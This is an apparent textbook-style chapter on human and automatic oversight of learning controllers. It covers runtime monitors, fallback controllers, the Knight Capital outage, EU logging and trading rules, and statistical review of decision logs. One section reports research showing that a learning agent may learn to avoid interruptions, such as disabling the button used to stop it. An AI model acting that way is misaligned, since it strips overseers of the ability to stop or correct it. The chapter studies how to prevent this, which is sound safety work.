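With a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second and 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. The fallback can prevent a collision only if the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance. The recoverable region is the set of all combinations of speed and distance that meet this condition.

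The monitor checks whether the agent's next action would take the robot out of that region. Suppose the robot is 1.3 metres from a wall, travelling at 2 metres per second, and the agent acts every tenth of a second. After one step at that speed, the robot is 1.1 metres from the wall and can still stop in time. Another step would bring it to 0.9 metres, which is too close to stop, so the monitor overrides the agent and brakes at 1.1 metres.

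The same applies to the building. For the slowly cooling room in the monitoring example, where the heating needs 15 minutes to take effect, the fallback must take over by 13.5 °C to keep the temperature above 12 °C. A monitor that checks only the current temperature, once a minute, must hand over 0.1 degrees earlier, at 13.6 °C. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common technique, which shrinks the recoverable region by the most the system can change in one time step. The operator's alarm had to sound at 17 °C, so automatic handover lets the agent stay in control while the room cools another 3.4 degrees.

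A shield replaces one unsafe action and leaves the agent in charge, whereas Simplex hands control to a fallback controller until conditions have recovered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the agent can. For example, a thermostat that wastes energy is good enough. But a weak fallback restricts the agent even when the fallback isn't running, because the agent may only go where the fallback could still recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to widen that area for mobile robots by switching between several fallback controllers according to the situation. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

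Some systems leave no time for a person to intervene. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a small neural network that balanced a pole upright on a rotating arm. Switching off the motor would let the pole fall. Every two milliseconds, a monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into one index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. After a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability, and the monitor switched to a simple conventional controller, which steadied the pole.

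The monitor could also switch to the fallback when the network's output arrived late. Both the monitor and the fallback ran on an isolated part of the computer, and the network had no direct access to the motor. This separation matters for any stop function, because a stop command that passes through the agent's own software may fail when that software does.

The recoverable region is still an estimate. Nesti and colleagues tested points along its edge while varying the physical model by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. They also left out the one-step prediction that a full guarantee requires, because time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. Checking the edge point by point would be impractical for the building, because describing its state takes at least 60 numbers, one for each zone's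 temperature, compared with four for the pole and arm.

### Letting the agent resume

In the original Simplex arrangement, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. This is safe, but it means a single passing disturbance ends the agent's use. Nesti and colleagues instead let the network resume once the index falls below 0.1, far below the takeover point of 1, to keep control from switching back and forth. Phan and colleagues simulate the agent several steps ahead and return control only if the agent doesn't trigger another handover in the simulation. They also retrain the agent while the fallback is running.

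Automatic restart suits a disturbance with an obvious end, such as a push or a gust of wind, but it is a poor response to an unexplained fault. If the same zone has switched to its thermostat three times since midnight, someone should find out why, even if each return to the agent's control passed the monitor's safety checks.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the building's operator needs two minutes to notice an alarm, decide to stop the agent and reach the switch. The agent makes 120 more decisions in that time. An agent that acts ten times a second would make 1,200.

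These counts are a poor measure of the harm. Only two of the building's 120 settings affect any one zone, and if each of the 120 wasted one watt-hour, the total loss would be 0.12 kilowatt-hours. In the same two minutes, the cooling room loses 0.2 degrees and the server room from the earlier example gains two degrees, and both temperatures keep changing until the fallback takes effect.

An automatic threshold that trips within a second cuts the 120 decisions to about one, and the 1,200 to about ten. It makes sense to let a person stop the agent as well, because the threshold reacts only to conditions that engineers chose beforehand, while a person can react to others, such as the smell of smoke in the building.

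Operators will also stop the agent sooner if a needless stop costs little. At the €1 a minute for energy assumed earlier, and with an agent that saves 10%, an hour on the thermostats instead costs about €7 more, so an owner can reasonably tell the night staff to switch first and investigate afterwards. In a system without a good fallback, a mistaken stop might do more harm than the fault, so the operator has good reason to hesitate.

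### When interruptions change what the agent learns

If the agent is still learning, stopping it may also affect its later behaviour. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied the risk that an agent learns to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward, for example by disabling the red button used to stop it. The building's agent can't unplug a switch, but it might learn to avoid whatever draws the operator's attention.

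Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust the old estimate towards a new target:

Q-learning: reward + value of the best action available next

Sarsa: reward + value of the action actually taken next

Suppose preheating the building at five in the morning costs €5, and the agent can then run the warm building for another €10. Without preheating, the morning costs €20, so preheating is the better choice at €15. But on half of the mornings when the agent preheats, an operator who dislikes seeing empty rooms heated takes over and spends another €30 instead of €10.

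Sarsa learns from what actually happened, so it averages the €10 and the €30 and estimates that preheating costs €25. It therefore comes to favour the €20 option, which also avoids the operator. Q-learning uses only the best continuation, €10, so it still estimates that preheating costs €15.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa gains it with a small change to its update target, which must use the action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the interruption imposed. They also showed that even an ideal learner that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

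The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the number of situations and actions is finite, that the size of the adjustments shrinks at a suitable rate, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Interruptions may become more frequent over time, but not so quickly that this exploration ends. An operator who blocked preheating every time would break the exploration condition, because the agent would never learn the effects of preheating. The proofs cover only the behaviour the agent eventually learns, so interruptions can still affect its behaviour during learning.

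These proofs don't cover deep reinforcement learning. They rely on a separate estimate for every situation, as in the tables of early reinforcement learning, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all situations and may never settle on the right values. The proofs also cover only a single learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that they don't naturally extend to several agents that learn side by side.

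An experiment by Phan and colleagues suggests how much it can matter how interruptions are handled when training neural networks. They trained networks to balance a pole and intervened whenever a network proposed an action from which a fallback controller might not recover. One version trained the network on the fallback's replacement action. The other trained it on its own proposal, with a large penalty, and the fallback then brought the run to a safe end. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, networks from the first version proposed an unrecoverable action every time, while networks from the second never did.

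A drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent doesn't learn from being stopped. If the operator stops the preheating because it overloads the electricity supply, a Q-learning agent still learns that preheating is best. Someone has to put the reason for the stop into the reward or add an operating limit. If the policy is frozen during use, the problem of how stops affect learning doesn't arise.

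### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital stopped its trading software too late. In 45 minutes, the software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the events, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The software was an ordinary program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Because it was not a learning agent, the case is evidence about speed and stopping, not about learned behaviour.

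The fault was years old. Knight had stopped using one function of the program in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old function.

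At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error that named the old function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders in rapid succession, with no working counter to stop it. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't show the limit, and fell behind because of the volume of trades.

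The technology team then looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. Over the 45 minutes it took to stop the orders, Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute.

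The most important safeguard Knight lacked was an automatic link between its position limit and the program that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight also had no clear instructions on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. The SEC notes that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure, but that check would have caught only this mistake. An automatic stop would also have limited the damage from many other mistakes.

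### The European rules for trading firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets EU rules for automated trading that combine several forms of oversight and apply whether or not the trading program learns. The table compares the main requirements with what Knight, which was subject to American rules, had in place in 2012.

| EU requirement | Knight in 2012 |
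|---|---|
| Before use, the firm sets limits on prices, order sizes, positions and the number of orders. During use, controls block orders that exceed price, size or message limits | A price control that didn't cover the 212 orders, and no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| After a set number of repeated executions, the system shuts off until a designated person re-enables it | Automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the faulty program |
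| Real-time alerts appear within five seconds of the event | A screen without automatic alerts |
| The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | No clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| The firm assesses its systems and controls every year and corrects any deficiencies | Reviews that didn't consider whether the program might malfunction |

The power to cancel all orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", would not have been enough at Knight. It withdraws orders that are still waiting, but it doesn't reverse completed trades or stop a faulty program from sending new orders. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind, equivalent to a fallback controller.

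The alerts go to the trader in charge and to a risk-control function that doesn't answer to the trader. At Knight's average pace, five seconds would have allowed about 7,400 more trades before anyone saw the alert, so the blocks on individual orders and the automatic shut-off have to act before a person can.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, still applies the same articles and explains them in more detail. Under the briefing, traders must not be able to override the firm's hard limits on their own. When a program splits an order, the firm should prevent loops by checking the running total of the small orders against the original, which is the check Knight had disabled without noticing. ESMA also reports that a 2024 review found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that practices were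 "often divergent and not always robust".

The briefing names reinforcement learning among the technologies whose trading signals firms should consider when they set their limits. Retraining a learned component counts as a material change, which requires new testing, and ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. The AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so the stop button in Article 14 isn't mandatory for it. Even for high-risk systems, the Act's obligations won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

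The yearly self-assessment is probably the weakest of the requirements if it involves only paperwork. Knight was already subject to an American rule that required risk controls and regular reviews, and its compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the firm complied. The EU regulation also requires firms to test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, and to test their shutdown arrangements every year. The building's owner could run a similar test by switching the agent off on a cold morning and checking whether the thermostats keep all 60 zones within range.

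## Reviewing decisions after they have been made

An engineer who switches the building to its thermostats on a cold night still has to find out the next morning what went wrong. Many faults never cause anyone to stop the agent. A reading room may be a little too cold every afternoon without breaking any limit or setting off an alarm, so someone has to find the fault afterwards. A reviewer can spend an hour on a decision that took the agent a fraction of a second, but depends entirely on the records and has time to look at only a small share of them.

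### What the log has to contain

To reconstruct the setting that the controller sent to zone 17 at 5:12, a reviewer needs five records.

| Record | In the building | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Every reading the agent received, including wrong ones | Whether the agent chose badly or a sensor was faulty |
| Action | The setting the agent proposed and the setting that reached the radiator | Whether the agent or the shield chose the setting |
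| Policy version | The identifier of a stored copy of the network | Which network to examine |
| Active limits | The permitted range, the shield's version and any lock an operator had placed on the zone | Whether the agent could have chosen anything else |
| Outcome | Temperatures, energy use and reward over the following hours | Whether the decision did any harm |

Engineers need to keep each observation exactly as the agent received it. If a technician later corrects a stuck thermometer's readings in the database, they need to keep the original readings too, or the agent will seem to have heated a warm room for no reason.

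Engineers can test whether the log is complete by feeding a logged observation into the stored network and checking that it produces the same action. If the policy chooses partly at random, or carries memory from one minute to the next, the log must also include the random numbers and the memory. The log stays small, since about 250 numbers a minute, at four bytes each, come to 1.4 megabytes a day, or roughly 260 megabytes in six months.

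A full explanation may also require records from before the agent went into use. aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends tracking training experiments and giving each data set and training run an identifier, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data. For a building controller, these records would include the simulator and the reward formula. The operating log alone would not show, for example, if the simulated reading room had always been empty.

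Logs of the agent's decisions also omit what the people overseeing it did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people and systems divide the work. To find faults in the oversight as well as in the agent, a reviewer in the building example would need to know who received an alarm, what the screen showed, and why the operator dismissed the alarm.

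### The AI Act's logging duties

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to high-risk systems. Under *Article 12* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), such a system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. (The provider develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer uses it.) The article sets specific minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as the start and end time of each use. It doesn't specify whether a controller's log must include every observation, or the action before the shield changed it.

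Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a heating controller, because the owner could delete January's records by August and nobody could then compare that winter with the next. A period that suits the controller's purpose would be well over a year.

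These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. It did not change the three articles. For AI in machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including log-keeping, into the separate machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

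The amendment also lets many existing systems stay outside the rules. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules would start to apply to it, it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A controller that a private hospital installs in 2026 might therefore never have to comply.

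An ordinary office controller may fall outside these requirements. Under the amended Act, a system used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A controller that saves energy in offices would probably not be a safety component, while one that ventilates operating theatres probably would be. Even a safety component must meet other conditions to count as high-risk.

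Technical standards should eventually make the duties more concrete. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, noted in a guide last revised in December 2025 that the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development. Until a standard is in place, owners have to decide for themselves what to log, and the five records in the table are a reasonable start.

### What 300 clean decisions prove

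Suppose a reviewer draws 300 settings at random from the log, checks them all and finds no fault. The true fault rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can miss rare faults. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent draws contain no fault is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Solving for p gives:

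p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a reviewer checks 300 settings and finds no faults, the bound is 1%. At ten seconds a setting, the review takes 50 minutes, and its result is still compatible with 864 faults a day.

To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would need about 30,000 clean settings, which would take 83 hours. Even with that bound, there could still be eight or nine faults a day. The reviewer could spread the work over 100 days at 50 minutes a day, as long as the policy stays the same throughout. The bound would apply to the average over those 100 days.

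If one of the 300 settings is faulty, the upper bound rises only from about 3/n (1%) to about 4.7/n (1.6%). The fault itself is usually more useful than the statistic, because engineers can investigate it.

All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Yan's participants, who approved an agent's actions one by one, caught 59.6% of the actions that went too far. If reviewers detect faults at that rate, finding no faults in 300 settings puts the upper bound on the fault rate at 1.7%, or about 1,450 faults a day. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the bound is 7.4%, or more than 6,300 faults a day. Reviewers who work without a queue may well do better, but an owner can't calculate the bound without knowing their detection rate.

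The owner can measure it by mixing known faults into the sample, as with the test faults for live operators. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss similar studies, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs. They warn that such studies are expensive and require a lot of expertise, and that the results may not apply to other settings. A building owner could afford a modest version with twenty planted faults a month.

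### Why linked decisions need a different sample

The formula treats each draw as a separate piece of evidence, but the controller's settings are linked. Each setting affects the temperatures that the agent observes next, and one broken sensor can spoil hundreds of settings in a row.

Suppose every setting in the building is faulty for 14 minutes one night. That makes 840 faulty settings, about 1% of the day's total. If the reviewer checks 300 settings chosen at random from the whole day, the chance of finding at least one faulty setting is about 95%. If the reviewer checks five consecutive minutes instead, which also contain 300 settings, the chance is about 1 in 80. Settings from neighbouring minutes are so similar that 300 of them provide little more evidence than one.

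Random sampling deals with the links between settings only for the period sampled. A random sample from a mild Tuesday supports a bound for that Tuesday, even if its settings are related. All 300 settings count as roughly one observation about the rest of the winter, because they share the same weather, tenants and working sensors.

Sampling scattered decisions also makes each fault harder to recognise. A reviewer who sees only the decision made at 5:12 can't tell sensible preheating from waste. Sampling whole episodes, each long enough to include a decision and its consequences, therefore makes more sense. In the building, an episode could be one zone over one day, with a single chart showing the zone's temperature, settings, number of people and energy use. The day should start in the evening, because starting at midnight might separate the night's heating from the morning it was meant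 for.

The building produces 60 of these zone-days every day. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each chart, reviewing them all takes two hours a day, compared with 240 hours for checking every setting. So Whittlestone and colleagues' doubt about reviewing a building controller after the fact applies much more to checking individual settings than to checking whole days. Sampling takes even less time. Reviewing 300 charts drawn at random from a year takes ten hours, and if none shows a fault, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% (219) of the year's 21,900 zone-days were faulty.

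Reviewers still need local knowledge to interpret charts. If the occupancy sensors miss people who sit still, the chart for the reading room will show it as empty, and the controller's decision to let it cool will look sensible. Only a reviewer who knows that the room is busy on weekday afternoons will find the chart odd.

Zones are also linked to one another. A stuck outdoor thermometer could affect all 60 at once, so 60 clean charts from one day provide little evidence about such faults. For these faults, an episode is one day of the whole building, so the owner can collect only one a day. After a clean month, the upper bound on how often they occur is still close to 10% of days, and reaching 1% takes 300 clean days, or nearly ten months.

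### Spending more time on risky episodes

With a purely random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on uneventful days. Suppose that in a 30-day month with 1,800 zone-days, a program marks 60 as risky because the temperature came close to a limit, the shield stepped in often or the readings were unusual. If the reviewer has four hours, enough for 120 charts, a random sample of that size would include only about four of the risky zone-days. The reviewer would do better to check all 60 risky ones and a random 60 of the other 1,740.

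The results then need weighting. Suppose six of the risky days turn out to be faulty, and one of the ordinary ones. Counting them together gives 7 out of 120, or 5.8%, which is far too high for the building as a whole. Each ordinary chart stands for 29 zone-days, so the estimate is:

(6 + 1 × 29) ÷ 1,800 ≈ 1.9%

The ordinary days are worth keeping in the sample, even though they yielded only one fault in two hours of work, because the program that marks risky days has the same weaknesses as a live alarm. It would class all of the reading room's days as ordinary, so they could turn up only in the random part of the sample.

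### Summaries of telling moments

Reviewing episodes shows only what the agent did in the conditions that occurred. A reviewer may also want to know how the policy would behave in general. Nobody can review its behaviour in every possible situation, so researchers have developed ways to select a few informative ones.

The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which extracts short clips from records of the agent at work. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a summary as k clips, each made up of a fixed number of consecutive situations and the actions taken in them. The program selects the most important situations, meaning those in which the choice of action makes a big difference to the outcome. One common measure of importance uses the agent's own estimates of the total reward that each action would lead to:

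importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

On a mild afternoon, the building's agent might value high, low and no heating in a zone at −20.2, −20.1 and −20.0. The importance is 0.2, and the agent's choice hardly matters. Before dawn on a freezing morning, the values might be −30, −45 and −60, which gives an importance of 30. The summary therefore includes the freezing morning and omits the mild afternoon.

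Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, found that people judged agents' capabilities better with these summaries than with baseline summaries, and rated them more helpful. A variant that selected more diverse situations improved people's judgement further. Diversity would also matter in the building, where the ten most important moments might all come from the same freezing morning.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested a similar idea in more detail. They call a situation critical if acting at random would turn out much worse than acting well:

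value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

On the freezing morning above, the difference is 15, and on the mild afternoon it is 0.1. The researchers also tried a definition based on how strongly the policy prefers a few actions over the rest, but found it less reliable. That definition would not work for a policy that always picks one action with certainty, because every situation would count as critical.

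In their main study, 60 people recruited online judged two policies for steering a car past slower traffic in a simulator. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed at almost the same rate, once per 700 time steps and once per 640, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. A third of the participants watched each policy drive for a minute, a third saw it in randomly chosen situations, and a third saw it in ten critical ones.

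The participants then said how likely they would be to take over the steering in various situations. Those who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups made no such distinction. Trust ratings for the two policies followed the same pattern, but those differences were not statistically significant. Seeing ten well-chosen moments therefore helped people more than watching a minute of ordinary driving, and more than the crash rates would have.

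An earlier study by the same team found a weakness: people noticed visible mistakes far more readily than omissions. Seventy-two people judged policies for the video game Pong. Some were told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. The others saw a set of critical situations, and the researchers had built a single error into most of these sets. When a set showed the policy making a wrong move, people trusted the policy much less. When an important situation was missing, which meant that the policy didn't treat it as critical, their stated trust did not fall.

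For the building, omissions may be the bigger danger. The program selects moments using the agent's value estimates. If the agent treats the reading room as empty, its estimates for heating the room and letting it go cold will be close, so the room will never appear in a summary. To catch such omissions, a facility manager can, before seeing the agent's summary, list critical situations such as a full reading room, a frost with a broken boiler, or an operation that runs late, and then check the policy's response to each.

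Summaries can also increase trust in a policy that doesn't deserve it. In the driving study, people who had seen critical situations were less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other groups. This reluctance is appropriate for the good policy but risky for the other, so summaries should supplement episode reviews rather than replace them.

### Comparing policies and predicting what they will do

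Two agents can produce nearly identical summaries and still differ greatly in quality. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that this happens when the agents behave alike in the most important situations and differ elsewhere, and proposes summarising their disagreements instead. The building's engineers could do this by feeding last month's observations from the log into the old and new versions of the controller and listing the moments at which the two chose very different settings. They could make this comparison without letting either version control the radiators.

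How well a summary works also depends on how people reason from it. A reviewer might predict the controller's behaviour by remembering what it did on a similar morning, or by inferring its goal and working out what would serve that goal. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built computer models of both ways of reasoning. In simulations, a summary designed for one way of reasoning led to worse predictions when the simulated user reasoned the other way. In an experiment with people, they found that the way people reason varies with context, and that matching summaries to their reasoning can improve their predictions.

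More recent work has added other kinds of summary. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries made of landmarks (milestones that an agent tries to reach) or of the situations that most influenced its training. For the building, a landmark might be "all occupied rooms at 20 degrees by eight". *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) covers research that borrows from classroom teaching and shows people demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty. A new reviewer might start with an empty building on a mild day and work up to a full one in a frost.

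*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of agents that work as a team. Twenty people each tried a new kind of summary that showed how the agents coordinated, and an older kind that showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. They answered questions about coordination better with the new kind. The older kind could mislead them, because what each agent most often does by itself may not be what the agents most often do together. The same problem could easily arise in the building, where 60 separate charts of typical days could hide that all the zones draw on the chiller at the same moment. Participants in this study, and the 21 in a second study of explanations given in answer to questions, were on average about 23 and 24 years old respectively, so experienced plant operators might respond differently.

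Owners can test their own reviewers in the way these studies test explanations. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos, using three agents in a small grid world: one that pursues the goal, one that is short-sighted and one that acts at random. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) judges explanations by whether people can identify an agent's goal. An owner could train a second controller with a deliberately bad reward formula, run it only in simulation, and see whether reviewers can tell it from the real one. If they can't, their approval of the real controller is weak evidence that it is pursuing the right goal.

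### Checking an explanation by changing something

After finding a suspicious decision, a reviewer tries to explain it. Researchers have often used saliency maps for this, which are heat maps showing the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. To make one, a program typically blurs or masks one small part of an image at a time and measures how much the output changes.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 90 papers about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any additional experimental evidence.

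The researchers then tested three explanations by changing the game itself, not just the pixels. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular account holds that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it, and the map does light up around the tunnel. If this account were right, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. It didn't consistently follow, and its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

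In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score, suggesting that the agent was using it to find its way. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it to zero from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, but the map stayed almost the same, so it could not show how the agent was using the score. In the third test, the map seemed to highlight enemies close to the player more than distant ones, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful link between distance and highlighting.

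Three tests in two games with one type of agent don't prove that saliency maps are always wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps as a source of hypotheses that people should then test. Such testing is easy in the building. If a map suggests that the agent preheats because of the outdoor temperature, an engineer can take the logged observation from 5:12, change the outdoor reading from −5 to 10 °C and run the network again. If the network still preheats, the explanation is wrong. The same method traces the reading-room fault to the sensor rather than the policy, because the network outputs a warmer setting when the engineer changes the number of occupants from zero to twelve.

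To find out whether a different action would have been better, the engineer has to change the action and replay what follows in a simulation of the building, because the log contains only the consequences of the action the agent took. The simulation has to let the policy react, since the agent would have chosen different settings later in a colder building. In the earlier example, the morning cost €15 with preheating and would have cost €20 without it. A replay that reproduced those figures would show that the agent hadn't wasted energy.

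The replay is only as accurate as the simulation. Engineers can check the simulation by first replaying the actions the agent took and comparing the simulated temperatures with the logged ones. If the two differ by half a degree, engineers can't use the simulation to tell whether another action would have left the room a quarter of a degree warmer.

### Breaking the reward into parts

The building's reward combines energy and discomfort in one number, which hides the reason for a choice. Engineers can train the agent to estimate the two parts separately, a technique called reward decomposition. The value of an action is then the sum of its parts:

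value = energy part + comfort part

Suppose the controller lets the reading room fall to 18 °C, two degrees below its comfort range. These are the estimates for the next hour.

| Temperature | Energy part | Comfort part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | −€0.50 | €0 | −€0.50 |
| 21 °C | −€1.50 | €0 | −€1.50 |

The parts show why the agent scores 18 °C highest, which the totals alone do not. The comfort cost at 18 °C is zero, which means that the agent is treating the room as empty. If the sensors had registered the people in it, two degrees at €0.50 a minute would have made the comfort part −€60.

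Breaking down the reward this way works for one room and two parts, but two parts for each of 60 zones every minute would come to 172,800 numbers a day. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* cites earlier research which found that showing people an agent's numerical rewards and costs directly was overwhelming and unintuitive when the policy and its surroundings were complex. It is more practical to break down the reward only for the few moments that a summary or episode review has already picked out.

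### What people can do about a fault

Article 14 of the AI Act, reprinted by Langer and colleagues, requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal suits a decision such as a loan refusal. But the building's controller automatically replaces each setting within a minute, so by the time of the review there is nothing left to reverse, and only the effects remain, such as a week in a cold room.

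The owner can compensate people for that and use the reward formula to set the amount. In the formula, a room that is two degrees too cold costs €60 an hour, which comes to €3,000 over 50 opening hours, for a saving of about €50 in energy. But the owner first has to find out who sat in the room, and would need complaints, bookings or door records to do so, because the log recorded the room as empty.

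Review can give a reason to tighten a limit, which everyday operation rarely does, and the new limit protects people in future. After finding the reading-room fault, the manager can set a minimum of 18 °C during opening hours, or 20 °C if readers should be comfortable as well as safe.

If the fault lies in the policy, engineers can correct the reward formula or the simulation and retrain the agent. The clean samples collected so far then have little value, because they came from the old policy. The owner can also withdraw the agent from one wing or the whole building and go back to thermostats. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed.

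The harm people suffer before any of this happens depends on how often someone looks. Suppose a reviewer spends eight minutes a day checking four of the 60 zone-days, drawn at random. If a fault affects one zone every day, the reviewer has a 1 in 15 chance of drawing it each day. The fault then lasts 15 days on average, and more than a month about one time in eight. Looking at all 60 charts would catch it within a day, if the reviewer recognised it.

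Even a 15-day delay may be tolerable when the problem is a cold reading room, but any delay is too long when the harm is irreversible. AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump that misreads a patient's blood values because of a physical defect and proposes the wrong dose, which the patient takes before any doctor has checked it. Investigators could use a perfect log to explain the injury and perhaps protect the next patient, but not to prevent the harm to this one.

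Review can't establish in advance that such harm is rare enough, either. To be 95% confident that a serious failure of the theatre ventilation happens less than once in ten years, the owner would need 30 years of operation without one, by the same rule of three. Reviewers can get earlier evidence from near misses, such as the number of times the shield blocked a command to the ventilation, or the lowest airflow recorded during an operation. If the shield is blocking more commands over time, that is a reason to act before anyone is hurt. A count of zero could mean either that there were no dangerous commands to block or that the shield isn't checking for the right thing.

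## Agents that keep learning and agents that interact

A year of clean reviews supports confidence in the policy that was reviewed, but if the building's agent keeps learning, it may now be running a different one. Whittlestone and colleagues warned in 2021 that deployed agents might adapt too fast for people to follow, and wrote that existing governance proposals had not addressed this. They also expected that interactions among many learning agents would make any one of them harder to understand or correct.

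### How a test result lapses

Suppose the controller updates its network every night. The 30,000 clean settings that a reviewer collects over 100 days then come from 100 different policies. The upper bound of 1 in 10,000 still holds for the average fault rate of those policies, but the 101st policy may behave unlike any of them.

A manager's approval of a simulated daily plan and a summary of the agent's critical moments go out of date in the same way. A shield's guarantee still holds, because it depends on the room and the cooling equipment and applies to any network. An owner who wants an agent to keep learning therefore has to rely more on operating limits, but continued learning also gives the agent more time to find gaps in those limits.

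### Updating in controlled steps

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by separating learning from control. The policy that controls the system stays frozen while a copy learns, and the copy replaces it only after passing a series of tests. The table shows how this might work in the building.

| Step | In the building | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train a candidate | Engineers retrain a copy on last year's logs and in simulation | Conditions that appear in neither, such as a new tenant |
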